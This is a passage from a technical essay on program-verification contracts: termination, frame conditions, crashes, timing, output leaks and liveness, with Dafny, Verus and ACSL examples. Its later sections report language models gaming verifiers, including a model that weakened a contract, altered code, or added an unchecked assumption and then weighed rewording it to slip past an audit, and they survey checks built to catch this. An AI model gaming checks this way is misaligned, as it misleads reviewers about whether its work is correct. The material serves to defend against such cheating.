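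As with the recursive body of max, this proof assumes the contract it is meant to establish. Iris therefore also offers the total weakest precondition, in which running a step doesn't release the assumption, so the third line fails. The proof must instead use ordinary induction on a quantity that decreases, such as length(a) − i for the scan. Iris writes the partial version with curly brackets and the total one with square brackets, as Reynolds does. The brackets are part of the theorem statement, so a reader who knows the notation can see which version is used, and a model that writes only the proof can't change it.

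The total version requires the program to stop no matter how the scheduler orders its threads. A program with a thread that keeps checking a lock doesn't meet this requirement, because the scheduler could run that thread forever and never run the one that holds the lock. Proving that such a program stops under a fair scheduler, which gives every thread a turn, requires additional techniques for liveness.

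### How Pulse got a termination check in 2026

The 2024 Pulse guide includes a function that counts a number down to 0. Its contract requires the cell x to contain 0 at the end. A faulty version adds 1 on each pass instead of subtracting 1. Starting from 0, it returns at once. Starting from 3, it goes to 4, 5, 6 and so on forever, because Pulse's natural numbers have no upper limit. Pulse accepted the faulty version, and the guide used it to explain partial correctness, which requires the contract to hold only if the function returns. The developers were already planning a version of Pulse that would check termination for sequential programs.

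The need became pressing when agents began to write the code. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (Swamy, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Pulse implementations, with proofs, of about 50 algorithms and data structures from a standard textbook. Swamy wrote none of the code, specifications or proofs himself. The agents produced more than 100,000 lines, of which very roughly 5,000 were specifications that a person had to review.

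That ratio is the purpose of the exercise, and partial correctness undermines it because somebody has to look for endless loops in the other 95,000 lines if the verifier doesn't check that loops end. Swamy writes that the missing check "made the task of reviewing the code so much harder". His colleague Gabriel Ebner then added `decreases` clauses for while loops, reusing F*'s existing support for termination measures.

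The agents learned the new clause from a few handwritten examples and added measures to nearly all the while loops in the library. They also found that the checker rejected valid proofs when a loop's condition had its own precondition. An agent found a workaround and produced a minimal example, and the developers fixed the problem. Rejecting a valid proof wastes time but doesn't let an endless loop through.

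One of the verified programs is Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, which takes an array of edge weights and two arrays for results. Its postcondition returns the weights unchanged, as in the strict contract for max, and returns the other two arrays with new contents, which it describes. Those descriptions needed most of the human attention. In the first version, the only fact about the computed distances was that the distance from the starting point to itself was at most 0.

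The contract also bounds the algorithm's running time. A ghost counter goes up by 1 at chosen points in the code, and the postcondition requires the total to be n + 2n² for a graph with n vertices. Under partial correctness, an endless loop that never incremented the counter would still satisfy this postcondition. The termination measures on the loops rule this out by proving that each loop finishes.

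## What still passes when termination and frame are both checked?

Suppose the verifier checks max against its two postconditions plus a termination requirement and an empty frame condition. The endless loop and the overwriting body both fail. Depending on the tool, a body that crashes on every input can still pass. A body that takes centuries to return or sends the array to a third party can also pass. If max runs inside a server, the server's main loop should not be required to terminate.

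### Crashing instead of returning

An exception ends a function without a normal return, so the postcondition doesn't apply. Control jumps to whichever caller handles the exception, and if none does, the program usually stops. In Java, this body therefore satisfies both postconditions of max:

```
  throw new RuntimeException();
```

A method that immediately throws an exception terminates and leaves the array unchanged, so it meets the termination and frame requirements as well. The *Java Modeling Language (JML) Reference Manual* (Cok, Leavens and Ulbrich, 2026) describes two clauses that restrict exceptions. `signals (E e) P` requires P to hold if the method throws an exception of type E, and `signals_only` lists the types that the method may throw. If a specification omits both, the method may throw any RuntimeException, or any exception declared in its Java header, under any conditions.

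The body that throws an exception therefore passes by default, unless the contract includes `signals_only \nothing`. The manual's own max function, for three integers, has the same two postconditions, but its contract begins with the keyword `normal_behavior`, which also forbids exceptions.

JML and ACSL treat code that ends the whole process differently. In JML, it counts as divergence, like an endless loop. The manual's contract for a method modelled on Java's `System.exit` contains `diverges true`, `ensures false` and `signals (Exception) false`. A missing `diverges` clause means "false", so `max` may not call that method. In ACSL, C's `exit` function counts as terminating, and a separate `exits` clause describes the state in which the program ends. A missing `exits` clause also means "false", which forbids ending the program. The body `exit(0)` therefore fails in both languages, but in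 ACSL it satisfies the termination requirement and fails the `exits` check. According to Frama-C, an `assigns` clause still applies when a function exits, although the postcondition doesn't. This is useful because functions that a C program registers to run during exit may read the array.

The `exits` default adds very little proof work for code that does not exit to avoid meeting its specification. *Update tests* (Blanchard, 2023) shows WP's output before and after WP began adding the clause. For a function that makes no calls, WP proves the new goal without a solver, because the code cannot reach an exit.

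But the check depends on library contracts. In July 2019, Baudin (2019), in *[libC] fixes specification of abort and exit functions*, added an `exits` clause to Frama-C's contract for `abort`, which stops a C program and reports failure. The old contract contained only an empty frame and the postcondition "false". Under today's default, the old contract would mean that `abort` neither returns nor ends the program, so a body of max that called `abort` would pass the `exits` check and both postconditions.

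Rust's *Panic* describes a panic as a mechanism that prevents a function from returning normally. According to Verus' *Unwinding signature*, a function may by default unwind, which means leaving through a panic, although Verus separately rules out common causes such as integer overflow. The page's example is a method, `get`, that returns the element at a given index and panics if the index is out of range. Its postcondition requires that the index is below the container's length and that the result is the element stored there. Its `no_unwind when` clause rules out a panic only for indexes in range.

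Since get has no precondition, callers may pass any index. Suppose max receives a container `a` with this method, and the whole body of max is `a.get(a.len())`. After the call, the verifier may assume that a.len() is less than itself. Both postconditions of max follow from this false assumption. When the program runs, max panics on every input. If the contract of max includes `no_unwind`, Verus has to prove that the call cannot panic, and the proof fails.

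Dafny has no exceptions, but it does have a statement that halts the program:

```
  m := a[0];
  expect forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m;
```

This body returns 9 on [9, 3, 4] and halts on [3, 9, 4]. According to the *Statements* chapter of the Dafny manual, the verifier assumes the condition after `expect` is true. The compiler inserts a check that halts the program if the condition is false. With `expect false`, any method satisfies its postconditions and halts whenever it reaches that line. The chapter describes a warning for every `assume` statement but mentions none for `expect`, so a filter has to search for both.

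| Event | If the contract of max has no clause about it | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Exception in JML | any RuntimeException allowed | `signals_only \nothing` |
| Ending the process in JML | forbidden as divergence | the default is enough |
| Ending the process in ACSL | forbidden by `exits \false` | the default is enough |
| Panic in Verus | allowed, apart from causes that Verus rules out | `no_unwind` |
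| Failed `expect` in Dafny | allowed | search the code for `expect` |

Allowing a crash is often sensible. Dafny's manual uses `expect` to guard against code that Dafny can't verify. An external method `Random(n)` is supposed to return a number below `n`, and a wrapper calls it and checks the result with `expect`. If the number is out of range, the program stops instead of continuing with it. Callers of any function need some plan for a crash anyway, because no contract can keep a machine from losing power or running out of memory.

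This defence works when the program crashes only in circumstances the author chose, and something outside the program can recover from the crash. A contract can specify those circumstances. In JML, the author of max could drop the precondition that the array is non-empty and write `signals (Exception e) a.length == 0`. Then max has to throw an exception for an empty array, because no return value satisfies the postconditions, and the `signals` clause forbids exceptions in all other cases.

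### Answering after 585 years

A termination proof gives no useful limit on how long a function takes. This body of max counts to 2^64 before it starts work:

```
  j := 0;
  while j < 2^64 do j := j + 1;
  (then the honest scan)
```

The measure 2^64 − j falls by 1 on every pass, so the proof is easy. But 2^64 is about 18.4 billion billion. At a billion passes per second, the loop takes 18.4 billion seconds, or about 585 years. (An optimising compiler might delete this particular loop because nothing uses j, but it would have to keep one whose result affects the answer.)

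Slow code is more likely to come from a poor algorithm. On an array of a million elements, a body that compares each element with all the others makes about a trillion comparisons. At a billion comparisons per second, that takes about 17 minutes, while a single scan of the array takes about a millisecond.

JML's `duration` clause gives the longest time that a call may take, measured in units of the Java virtual machine's fastest instruction and excluding garbage collection. A specification of max could include `duration 50 * a.length`, with a constant that suits the machine. The related `working_space` clause limits how many bytes of heap memory a call may use. Leaving out either clause sets no limit on that resource. Cok and colleagues class both as advanced clauses, which tools may support less well.

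Separation logic offers a method called time credits. A time credit is a permission, existing only in the proof, to take one step. Code can't copy or create credits, so the precondition has to supply as many as the function will use. Suppose each call and each pass through a loop costs one credit, and write n for the length of the array:

```
  { array(a, s)  *  n credits }
  m := max(a)
  { array(a, s)  and  m is the largest element of s }
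```

The honest scan uses exactly n credits, one for the call and n − 1 for its passes. On [3, 9, 4], the stalling body starts with three credits. It uses one on the call and two on counting from 0 to 2, which leaves none for the next pass, so its proof fails. Credits also prove termination, because the number remaining is a termination measure.

A data structure can store credits for later. Suppose a growable array doubles its capacity when it is full, which requires copying every element. If each append uses one credit for its own write and stores two more, then the appends since the last doubling have stored enough credits for the next copy. In 2015 Arthur Charguéraud and François Pottier used time credits in a machine-checked proof of the running time of union-find, a data structure that keeps track of merged groups.

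A ghost counter, like the one in the Pulse proof of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, is simpler than time credits but easier to evade. If a model writes the body and places the increments, it can leave them out of a stalling loop and still meet the bound. With time credits, the proof rules themselves deduct a credit for each step.

The 585 years can also help an honest author, because a 64-bit counter that starts at 0 and only goes up by 1 will not overflow within any realistic running time. In 2019 Glen Mével, Jacques-Henri Jourdan and Pottier extended Iris with time receipts, a companion to time credits that lets a proof rely on this fact.

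Most authors leave running time out of contracts, usually for good reason. A bound in seconds depends on the hardware, and a bound in steps can force an author to rewrite the contract whenever the algorithm improves. Slow code is also easy to notice. A test with a time limit would catch the body that always counts to 2^64.

That test helps less if only rare inputs are slow. A body could count to 2^64 when a[0] is 123,456,789 and run the scan otherwise, and random tests would almost certainly miss the slow case. Proving a bound is worth the effort if an attacker can choose the input, since one such array is enough to block the service, or if a late answer is as bad as a wrong one, as in an airbag controller.

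### Printing, sending and leaking

Frame conditions protect memory that the verifier models. Files, screens and network connections are usually outside that model. An implementation of max could scan the array correctly and then print every element, or send the array to another computer, without changing any modelled location.

Dafny's manual begins with a program whose `Main` method prints a search result without needing a clause that permits printing. Dafny has an attribute, `{:print}`, for methods that may print, but the verifier enforces it only when the user turns on `--track-print-effects`. In Verus, a shared reference prevents `max` from writing to the array, but `max` can still pass an element to a trusted function that prints it. According to Verus, its projects commonly leave input and output unverified.

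An author can bring such effects under the frame condition by recording them in ghost state. In an example from Frama-C's ACSL manual, a ghost function `track` appends a number to a list of events, so a contract can specify the whole list. One function must produce x, then n copies of y, then z. For n = 2, the list is [x, y, y, z].

Suppose that every library function that prints or sends data has a contract that adds an event to this list. The list is part of the modelled state, so `assigns \nothing` forbids `max` from calling any of those functions. If even one output function lacks the extra clause, `max` could still use it to print or send data. The events must also come from the library's contracts, because a model that placed the calls to `track` itself could print the array and record nothing.

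JML's `callable` clause lists the methods that a method may call. `callable \nothing` would stop max from calling any method, and a plain scan for the maximum would still pass because it makes no calls. The clause covers only direct calls, so if max may call a helper, the helper needs its own clause. Lean uses types for the same purpose. Code that performs input or output normally has a type beginning with `IO`, so a function from lists to integers can't send its argument anywhere unless it uses debugging or unsafe features.

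None of these clauses limits what an observer can learn from timing. The honest scan assigns to m whenever it finds a larger element. After the starting value, that happens once on [3, 9, 4], twice on [3, 4, 9] and never on [9, 3, 4], so someone who measures the running time precisely enough might learn about the order of a secret array. An upper bound on the time doesn't prevent this, since all three runs can be within the bound. The specification would have to require that the scan take equally long on any two arrays of the same length. Ordinary preconditions and postconditions can't express this because it compares two runs, and they describe one run at a time. Programmers who write cryptographic code use separate tools, which typically check that no branch or memory address depends on a secret.

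For a function like max, the operating system may offer better protection than a contract. If the program runs in a sandbox without network access, max can't send the array to another machine, whatever its body contains, so it is reasonable to leave output out of the contract. It is also reasonable to leave out harmless log messages, which would otherwise require a clause in every caller's contract. But leaving out output is not reasonable when the array contains passwords or medical data and the process needs the network for other work, because the sandbox then has to allow network access for all the code in the process.

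### Programs that should never stop

Imagine a server that receives arrays and replies with their largest elements:

```
  while true do
    a := receive();
    m := max(a);
    reply(m)
```

A server designed to run forever cannot meet a termination requirement. But if the specification's author drops that requirement for the whole program, the verifier also accepts `while true do skip`, which never replies to any request.

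ACSL can require termination for parts of a program. In one example from Frama-C's manual, a main loop may run forever, but the code that sets up memory and devices must finish, and so must every call to `handle_events` inside the loop. With a similar annotation, each call to `max` in the server must return. This catches a server that hangs on one request, but not one that never reads its requests, because a handler the loop never calls can't violate its contract.

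The missing requirement is a liveness property, which can be written with two operators from temporal logic. "Always P" means that P holds now and at every later moment, and "eventually P" means that it holds now or at some later moment. For the server:

```
always ( request(a)  implies  eventually reply(largest element of a) )
```

This formula needs an ordinary contract beside it, because on its own it would allow the server to answer [3, 9, 4] by sending 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reached 9.

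*Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves a liveness property for real programs of this kind. The programs are controllers for Kubernetes, a system that manages clusters of computers. A controller repeatedly compares the cluster's current state with a description of the desired state and makes corrections.

One of their examples shows why it is not enough for each correction to terminate. To set up ZooKeeper, a coordination service, a controller has to create a network service, then a configuration, then the servers. If it crashes after the first step, Kubernetes restarts it. The faulty controller then checks for the network service and, because it exists, skips creating the configuration too. Every later attempt does the same, so each one terminates but the cluster never reaches the desired state.

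Sun and colleagues call their requirement eventually stable reconciliation:

```
for every description d:
  always ( always desire(d)  implies  eventually always match(d) )
```

Here desire(d) means that d is the current description of the desired state, and match(d) means that the cluster matches it. If the description stops changing, the cluster must at some point match it and then keep matching it. A similar specification for max could describe a display that shows the largest element of an array that people edit. If they stop editing when the array is [3, 9, 4], the display must eventually show 9 and keep showing it.

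If people edit the array forever, the condition "always desire(d)" is false for every d, and the formula requires nothing. But a controller can't detect whether the latest change is the last one, so it has to work towards each new description as though it might be permanent. Sun and colleagues therefore expect a controller that satisfies the formula to reach any desired state that stays unchanged for long enough.

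They deliberately set no limit on how long that may take, so a display that waits 585 years before updating also satisfies the formula.

Verus doesn't support temporal logic, so Sun and colleagues defined it in ghost code. They represent an execution as a function from natural numbers to states, and "eventually P" as the statement that P holds of some suffix of the execution. The proof has two parts. An ordinary Verus postcondition requires each step of the Rust code to give the same result as a step of an abstract model. A separate proof shows that the model, together with a model of the network, the other controllers and possible faults, satisfies the temporal formula.

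The second proof assumes that an action that remains possible eventually happens, since otherwise the system might never run the controller. It also assumes that the controller eventually stops crashing, though it may crash any number of times first, because a controller that restarts at every step never finishes anything. Finally, it assumes that a built-in controller that updates the same objects eventually stops winning every race to update them. If an author assumed something false, such as that the controller crashes at most once, the proof would not cover real clusters.

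Real crashes never stop for good, so the assumption that they eventually stop stands in for a long enough period without crashes. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026), which describes a cluster manager for short-lived cloud functions, assumes such periods directly. Its chain of controllers must be fully connected infinitely often, each time for long enough to pass messages from one end to the other, but failures may continue forever. The paper uses TLA+, a language for modelling systems, to verify that the cluster eventually runs the desired number of program instances. Anvil's proofs also connect the model to the Rust code.

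Sun and colleagues verified three controllers, for ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and Fluent Bit, with 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof for each line of code. In the process, they found deep bugs in their own early versions and in the unverified controllers they used as references. They also looked at bugs that recent testing tools had found in 16 popular controllers. In 70 of those bugs (69%), the controller never reached the desired state, and their formula rules out all 70.

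Many teams skip liveness proofs and rely on a monitor that restarts a server when it stops responding. This works well for the server that runs max if the server keeps nothing between requests, since a restart returns it to a state in which it worked. A restart doesn't help if the fault is in data that outlives the process. The ZooKeeper controller got stuck because of what its first run had left in the cluster, so restarting it again would change nothing.

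## How can a contract be tested for these gaps before it is trusted?

The most reliable test is to submit an endless loop and an overwriting body to the verifier and see whether it accepts them. Researchers have automated several other checks, mostly to stop language models from cheating, but each misses some cases.

| Check | Detects a missing termination requirement? | Detects a missing frame condition? |
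|---|---|---|
| Ask a model for trivial bodies | rarely | sometimes |
| Submit an endless loop and an overwriting body | yes | yes |
| Static coverage | for some endless loops | for some stray writes |
| Compare the contract before and after | no | no |
| Run `dafny audit` | it lists `decreases *` | no |

### Asking a model to cheat

AlphaVerus, which translates Dafny programs into Verus, tests each translated contract before keeping it. Aggarwal and colleagues prompt a language model to satisfy the contract with as little code as possible, in one to five lines that avoid complex data structures and usually return a constant. The prompt's example is a function meant to compute a power of 2, whose postcondition requires only that the result equal itself. The model makes 32 attempts at each contract. If Verus accepts any of them, the system discards the translation and saves the exploit as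 an example for later prompts.

If a trivial body verifies, the contract is too weak, unless the function was meant to be trivial. Failing to find an exploit is much weaker evidence that the contract is sound. If each attempt has a 5% chance of finding an exploit, 32 independent attempts will all fail 19% of the time. At a 1% chance, they will all fail 72% of the time. Attempts by one model are also not really independent.

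This prompt would probably miss both gaps in max. If max takes a mutable reference to a vector, a body that only returns a constant fails, because no constant is the largest element of every vector. A three-line body would pass by emptying the vector, adding a 0 and returning 0, but the prompt steers the model towards choosing a return value rather than changing the input.

An endless loop would have verified too, and against every contract, good or bad, because Verus did not check termination in 2024. The system would then have had to discard every contract. It makes sense to run the two tests separately, because an endless loop tests the tool's default and the termination clause, while the trivial bodies test the postconditions.

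The search for trivial bodies also doesn't detect a contract that is strict but wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues print a translation that started from a Dafny function R, which adds n to the previous value, or subtracts n if the previous value exceeds n. R(4) is 2, but the Verus contract requires n(n + 1)/2, which is 10 for n = 4. The contract allows exactly one answer for each n, so finding a simpler body would not expose the mistake.

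### Submitting the cheating bodies by hand

For max, the test takes four steps:

1. Submit the honest scan. If it fails, the contract may be impossible to satisfy, and the verifier's rejection of other bodies means little.
2. Submit the endless loop, and then the body that calls max with the same array.
3. Submit the overwriting body, complete with its loop invariants and termination measure.
4. For each rejected body, add the clause that would permit it to a scratch copy of the contract, and verify again. In Dafny, this is `decreases *` for the loop and `modifies a` for the overwrite.

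Step 4 is a control. A verifier also rejects a body that lacks an invariant, so a tester could mistake an unfinished proof for a strict contract. If the overwriting body passes with `modifies a` and fails without it, the frame condition caused the rejection.

Dafny rejects both kinds of cheating body. Frama-C's WP accepts the overwriting body, and CBMC accepts the endless loop. When a tool accepts a cheating body, the tester adds the missing clause and repeats the test. The tester should use the same tool version and options as the pipeline that will check the real code, because both can change the result.

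A tester can reuse the endless loop and the recursive call on other contracts almost unchanged, but needs to adapt the overwriting body to satisfy each contract's postconditions. If the function can reach data that the postconditions don't mention, the tester can take a correct body and add one write to that data. If the postconditions do mention the data, the tester needs a final state that easily satisfies them, such as an array of zeros or an empty list. A language model could search for such states if the prompt explicitly allowed it to change the inputs.

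A person must decide which changes are unwanted for this test. It also covers only the bodies the tester thought of, so a contract that rejects all of them may still permit a crash.

### Finding code that the proof does not need

In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi (2025) describe an analysis they built for Dafny at Amazon. It takes a verified program and looks for parts that the proof did not use. A part is covered if some change to it could make verification fail, and uncovered otherwise.

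One way to find uncovered parts is to change each statement in turn and verify the program again, which is slow. Tomb and Joshi instead get the answer from the original proof. Consider a method that returns two numbers, with the single postcondition x = 1:

```
  x := 1;        label A:  x1 = 1
  y := 2         label B:  y1 = 2
                 goal  G:  x1 = 1
```

The verifier turns each assignment into an assumption about a new copy of the variable. The solver then checks whether the assumptions can hold while the goal fails. They can't, so it returns an unsatisfiable core, a set of labelled facts that is enough to produce the contradiction. Here the core contains A and G but not B, so `y := 2` is uncovered, and the method could set y to anything.

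To track the labels, the analysis gives each one a Boolean variable v and adds it to the weakest precondition:

```
wp(assert P, Q)  =  (v and P) and Q
wp(assume P, Q)  =  (v implies P) implies Q
```

The solver receives each v as a separate fact with the value "true". A proof that uses an assumption must also use that assumption's v. It normally needs the goal's v too, because "v and P" cannot be proved without it. But if the assumptions contain a contradiction, any goal follows from them, whatever its v is. An uncovered goal, meaning one whose v the proof did not use, therefore indicates a vacuous proof.

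The analysis can therefore help detect some endless loops. After `while true { }`, the verifier may assume that `true` is false. If Max is marked `decreases *`, Dafny accepts the loop and can prove the postconditions from that contradiction alone. The analysis should then warn that the proof relies on contradictory assumptions.

The recursive body `m := Max(a)` goes undetected because its proof uses the postconditions of the inner call and contains no contradiction. A loop that accidentally never ends, such as the binary search in Gobra's tutorial, also goes undetected if the verifier cannot prove that the loop's exit is unreachable.

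For stray writes, the result depends on which facts the proof needs after the write. The table assumes that the contract includes any `modifies` clause Dafny requires to accept the write.

| Write | Does a proved goal depend on it? | Should the analysis mark it? |
|---|---|---|
| `a[i] := 0` in the overwriting body | yes, because the zeros make the postconditions true | no |
| `a[i] := 0` after an honest scan, with postconditions about `old(a[k])` | no | yes |
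| `c.balance := 0` after an honest scan, with postconditions about `a[k]` | yes, because the proof must show that `a` is unchanged | no |

The analysis misses the `balance` write because of how Dafny represents memory. When Dafny translates a program for the verifier, it stores the whole heap in one variable, and each write creates a new version of that variable. To prove anything about the array after the write, the solver has to use the fact that the new heap differs from the old one only at `c.balance`. That fact carries the label of the stray write, so the analysis counts the write as covered. If every postcondition referred only to values outside the heap, the analysis could mark the write as uncovered.

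Tomb and Joshi tested the analysis on four Dafny code bases with 22,792 goals in total: two Amazon cryptography libraries, a private project and Dafny's standard library. With the analysis on, total solving time rose by 20% to 73%, but the median query took at most 6% longer because a few hard queries accounted for most of the extra time. The number of failed queries also rose, from 6 to 28.

The analysis produced 707 warnings, about three quarters of them for facts or assertions that the proofs didn't need. Another 69 came from a contradiction in Dafny's background axioms about newly allocated objects, which the developers have since fixed. These warnings concern redundant and contradictory facts, while Dafny shows uncovered statements by highlighting the source, so the totals don't measure how much unrestricted code the analysis found. The analysis can also miss such code, because an unsatisfiable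 core may include labels that the proof didn't need.

### Comparing the contract before and after

A pipeline that lets a model edit a whole file has to make sure the contract comes back unchanged. In the VeruSyn checker, Di and colleagues hash the syntax tree of each function's specification before and after the edit, and reject the output if a function is missing or a hash differs. The check is designed to catch outputs like one that moved all of a lemma's postconditions into its preconditions, which made the proof trivial.

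The clause-by-clause comparison that Ma and colleagues use allows a model to reformat the code or reorder independent clauses, but a submission fails if it weakens a postcondition, adds a precondition or deletes a termination measure. Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed this check, depending on the model's size. The largest model's failure rate fell close to zero during training.

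Neither comparison can repair a contract that was weak from the start. The body of max that never terminates and the one that overwrites data both leave the contract unchanged.

What the comparisons cover also matters, because a model can create a new gap in a part that they ignore:

| Part of the function | Hash by Di and colleagues | Match by Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions and postconditions | compared | compared |
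| Termination measure | probably not compared | compared |
| Frame clause | Verus has none for ordinary functions | not on the published list |
| Attributes | probably not compared | a separate check looks for some |

The published VeruSyn algorithm doesn't list the clauses it hashes. It probably leaves out termination measures, because Di and colleagues ran the same check after a model had added measures to old programs. If the hash had included them, the check would have rejected every recursive function that gained one. Omitting them does little harm, since Verus still has to prove each measure. Attributes are a bigger risk, because a hash of the specification would miss the one that switches off Verus's termination check. Rust's usual tree-sitter grammar, the kind of parser the checker relies on, places an attribute in a separate node before the function.

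Ma and colleagues say they compare signatures, preconditions, postconditions, termination measures and type declarations, so a new `decreases *` on Max should fail the check. They don't list frame clauses, although they also say the check catches any added clause. If the implementation compares only the listed parts, a model could add `modifies a` to a Dafny method and overwrite the array. Their tasks in Nagini, a verifier for Python, are safer in this respect because Nagini puts permission to write in the precondition, which the check compares.

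A contract's meaning can also change while its text stays the same. If a postcondition is `Sorted(a)` and the model may edit the definition of `Sorted`, it can redefine `Sorted` as `true` without changing the postcondition. A comparison therefore has to include every definition the contract refers to, directly or through other definitions.

When the code is already written and only the proof is missing, a pipeline can freeze the code too. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) uses Dafny's own parser to remove the annotations that a model added, and requires the rest to equal the original program. In one case, a model had changed `b := a + 1` to `b := a` to make a proof succeed. The parser also removed annotations more reliably than earlier scripts, which had left 70 of DafnyBench's 782 programs unable to compile. Freezing the code prevents a model from replacing the body with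 one that cheats, but it doesn't help when the task is to write the body.

### Searching for opt-outs

A reviewer should also search the whole program, including helpers and libraries, for anything that weakens the two checks. The table lists the main things to look for.

| Tool | Termination | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `decreases *` | any `modifies` clause |
| Verus | `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause`, `external_body` | `&mut`, and types that allow writing through `&` |
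| Frama-C's WP | `terminates \false`, `_Noreturn`, `for` in a variant, command-line options | contracts without `assigns` |
| CBMC | loops without `decreases` | any `assigns` clause |
| Gobra | functions without `decreases`, and `decreases _` | preconditions that grant write access |

A text search can easily find keywords, but finding a function that lacks a clause requires a parser. The search must also handle comments correctly. Ma and colleagues remove comments before scanning, which prevents false alarms in Dafny. The same step would delete every ACSL contract, because Frama-C reads ACSL contracts from C comments.

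For Dafny, the command `dafny audit` does part of this work. Dafny's user guide says that it reports:

- declarations marked `{:axiom}` or `{:verify false}`
- declarations marked `{:extern}` that have a precondition or postcondition
- definitions that contain an `assume` statement
- methods marked `decreases *`
- `forall` statements and loops without a body
- declarations that have a postcondition but no body

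The command therefore reports the version of Max that never terminates. The list of constructs it reports does not include frame clauses, so it does not flag a version that overwrites `a` and is marked `modifies a`. The list also omits the `expect` statement, which can halt a program instead of meeting the postcondition.

`dafny audit` returns exit code 0, which normally means success, even when it has findings, so a script that checks only the exit code would accept the endless Max. With `--compare-report`, the command instead fails if its findings differ from those in a saved report, so a team can approve a list once and have the script stop if the findings change. The audit doesn't run the verifier, which has its own command, `dafny verify`. By default, that command checks only the files named on the command line, so a helper in an included file goes unchecked unless the user adds `--verify-included-files`.

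A search for forbidden constructs finds only those on its list. Ma and colleagues describe a training episode in which the contract was impossible to satisfy. The model recognised this and added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier then reported every obligation proved. The audit penalised the submission, and in the next turn the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the check.

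Their scan also permits constructs that were in the original program, since the benchmark's author may have needed them. That is reasonable for training, but it leaves any false axiom the author wrote available to the model. Someone has to review the original constructs once before the pipeline accepts them.

### The completed contract

In Dafny, explicit termination and frame clauses for Max mostly repeat the defaults. They still help readers who don't know the defaults, and make the requirements harder to overlook when moving the contract to another tool.

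Explicit `decreases` and `modifies` clauses don't protect equally well against an added clause. Dafny's *Specifications* explains that multiple `decreases` clauses act as one list, and that `*` must be the only entry in its list. If a model adds `decreases *` below `decreases a.Length`, Dafny rejects the contract. But multiple `modifies` clauses combine into the union of their sets, so adding `modifies a` below `modifies {}` lets the method write to the array.

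A postcondition that the array is unchanged closes that gap. It is redundant while the frame is empty, but it still rules out the overwriting body if somebody widens the frame. Both contract comparisons described above cover postconditions. This postcondition protects only the array, so the frame clause is still needed for everything else.

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires  a.Length > 0
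  modifies  {}
  ensures   unchanged(a)
  ensures   forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures   exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
  decreases a.Length
```

In Verus, the parameter type `&[i32]` supplies the frame, and the termination check has to stay on for max and every function it calls. In ACSL, the `assigns` clause is essential. The first postcondition below already protects the array, but without `assigns` WP would still accept a body that sets the global variable `balance` to 0:

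```
/*@ requires   n > 0 && \valid(a + (0 .. n-1));
    terminates \true;
    assigns    \nothing;
    ensures    \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] == \old(a[k]);
    ensures    \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] <= \result;
    ensures    \exists integer k; 0 <= k < n && a[k] == \result;
    exits      \false;
*/
int max(int *a, int n);
```
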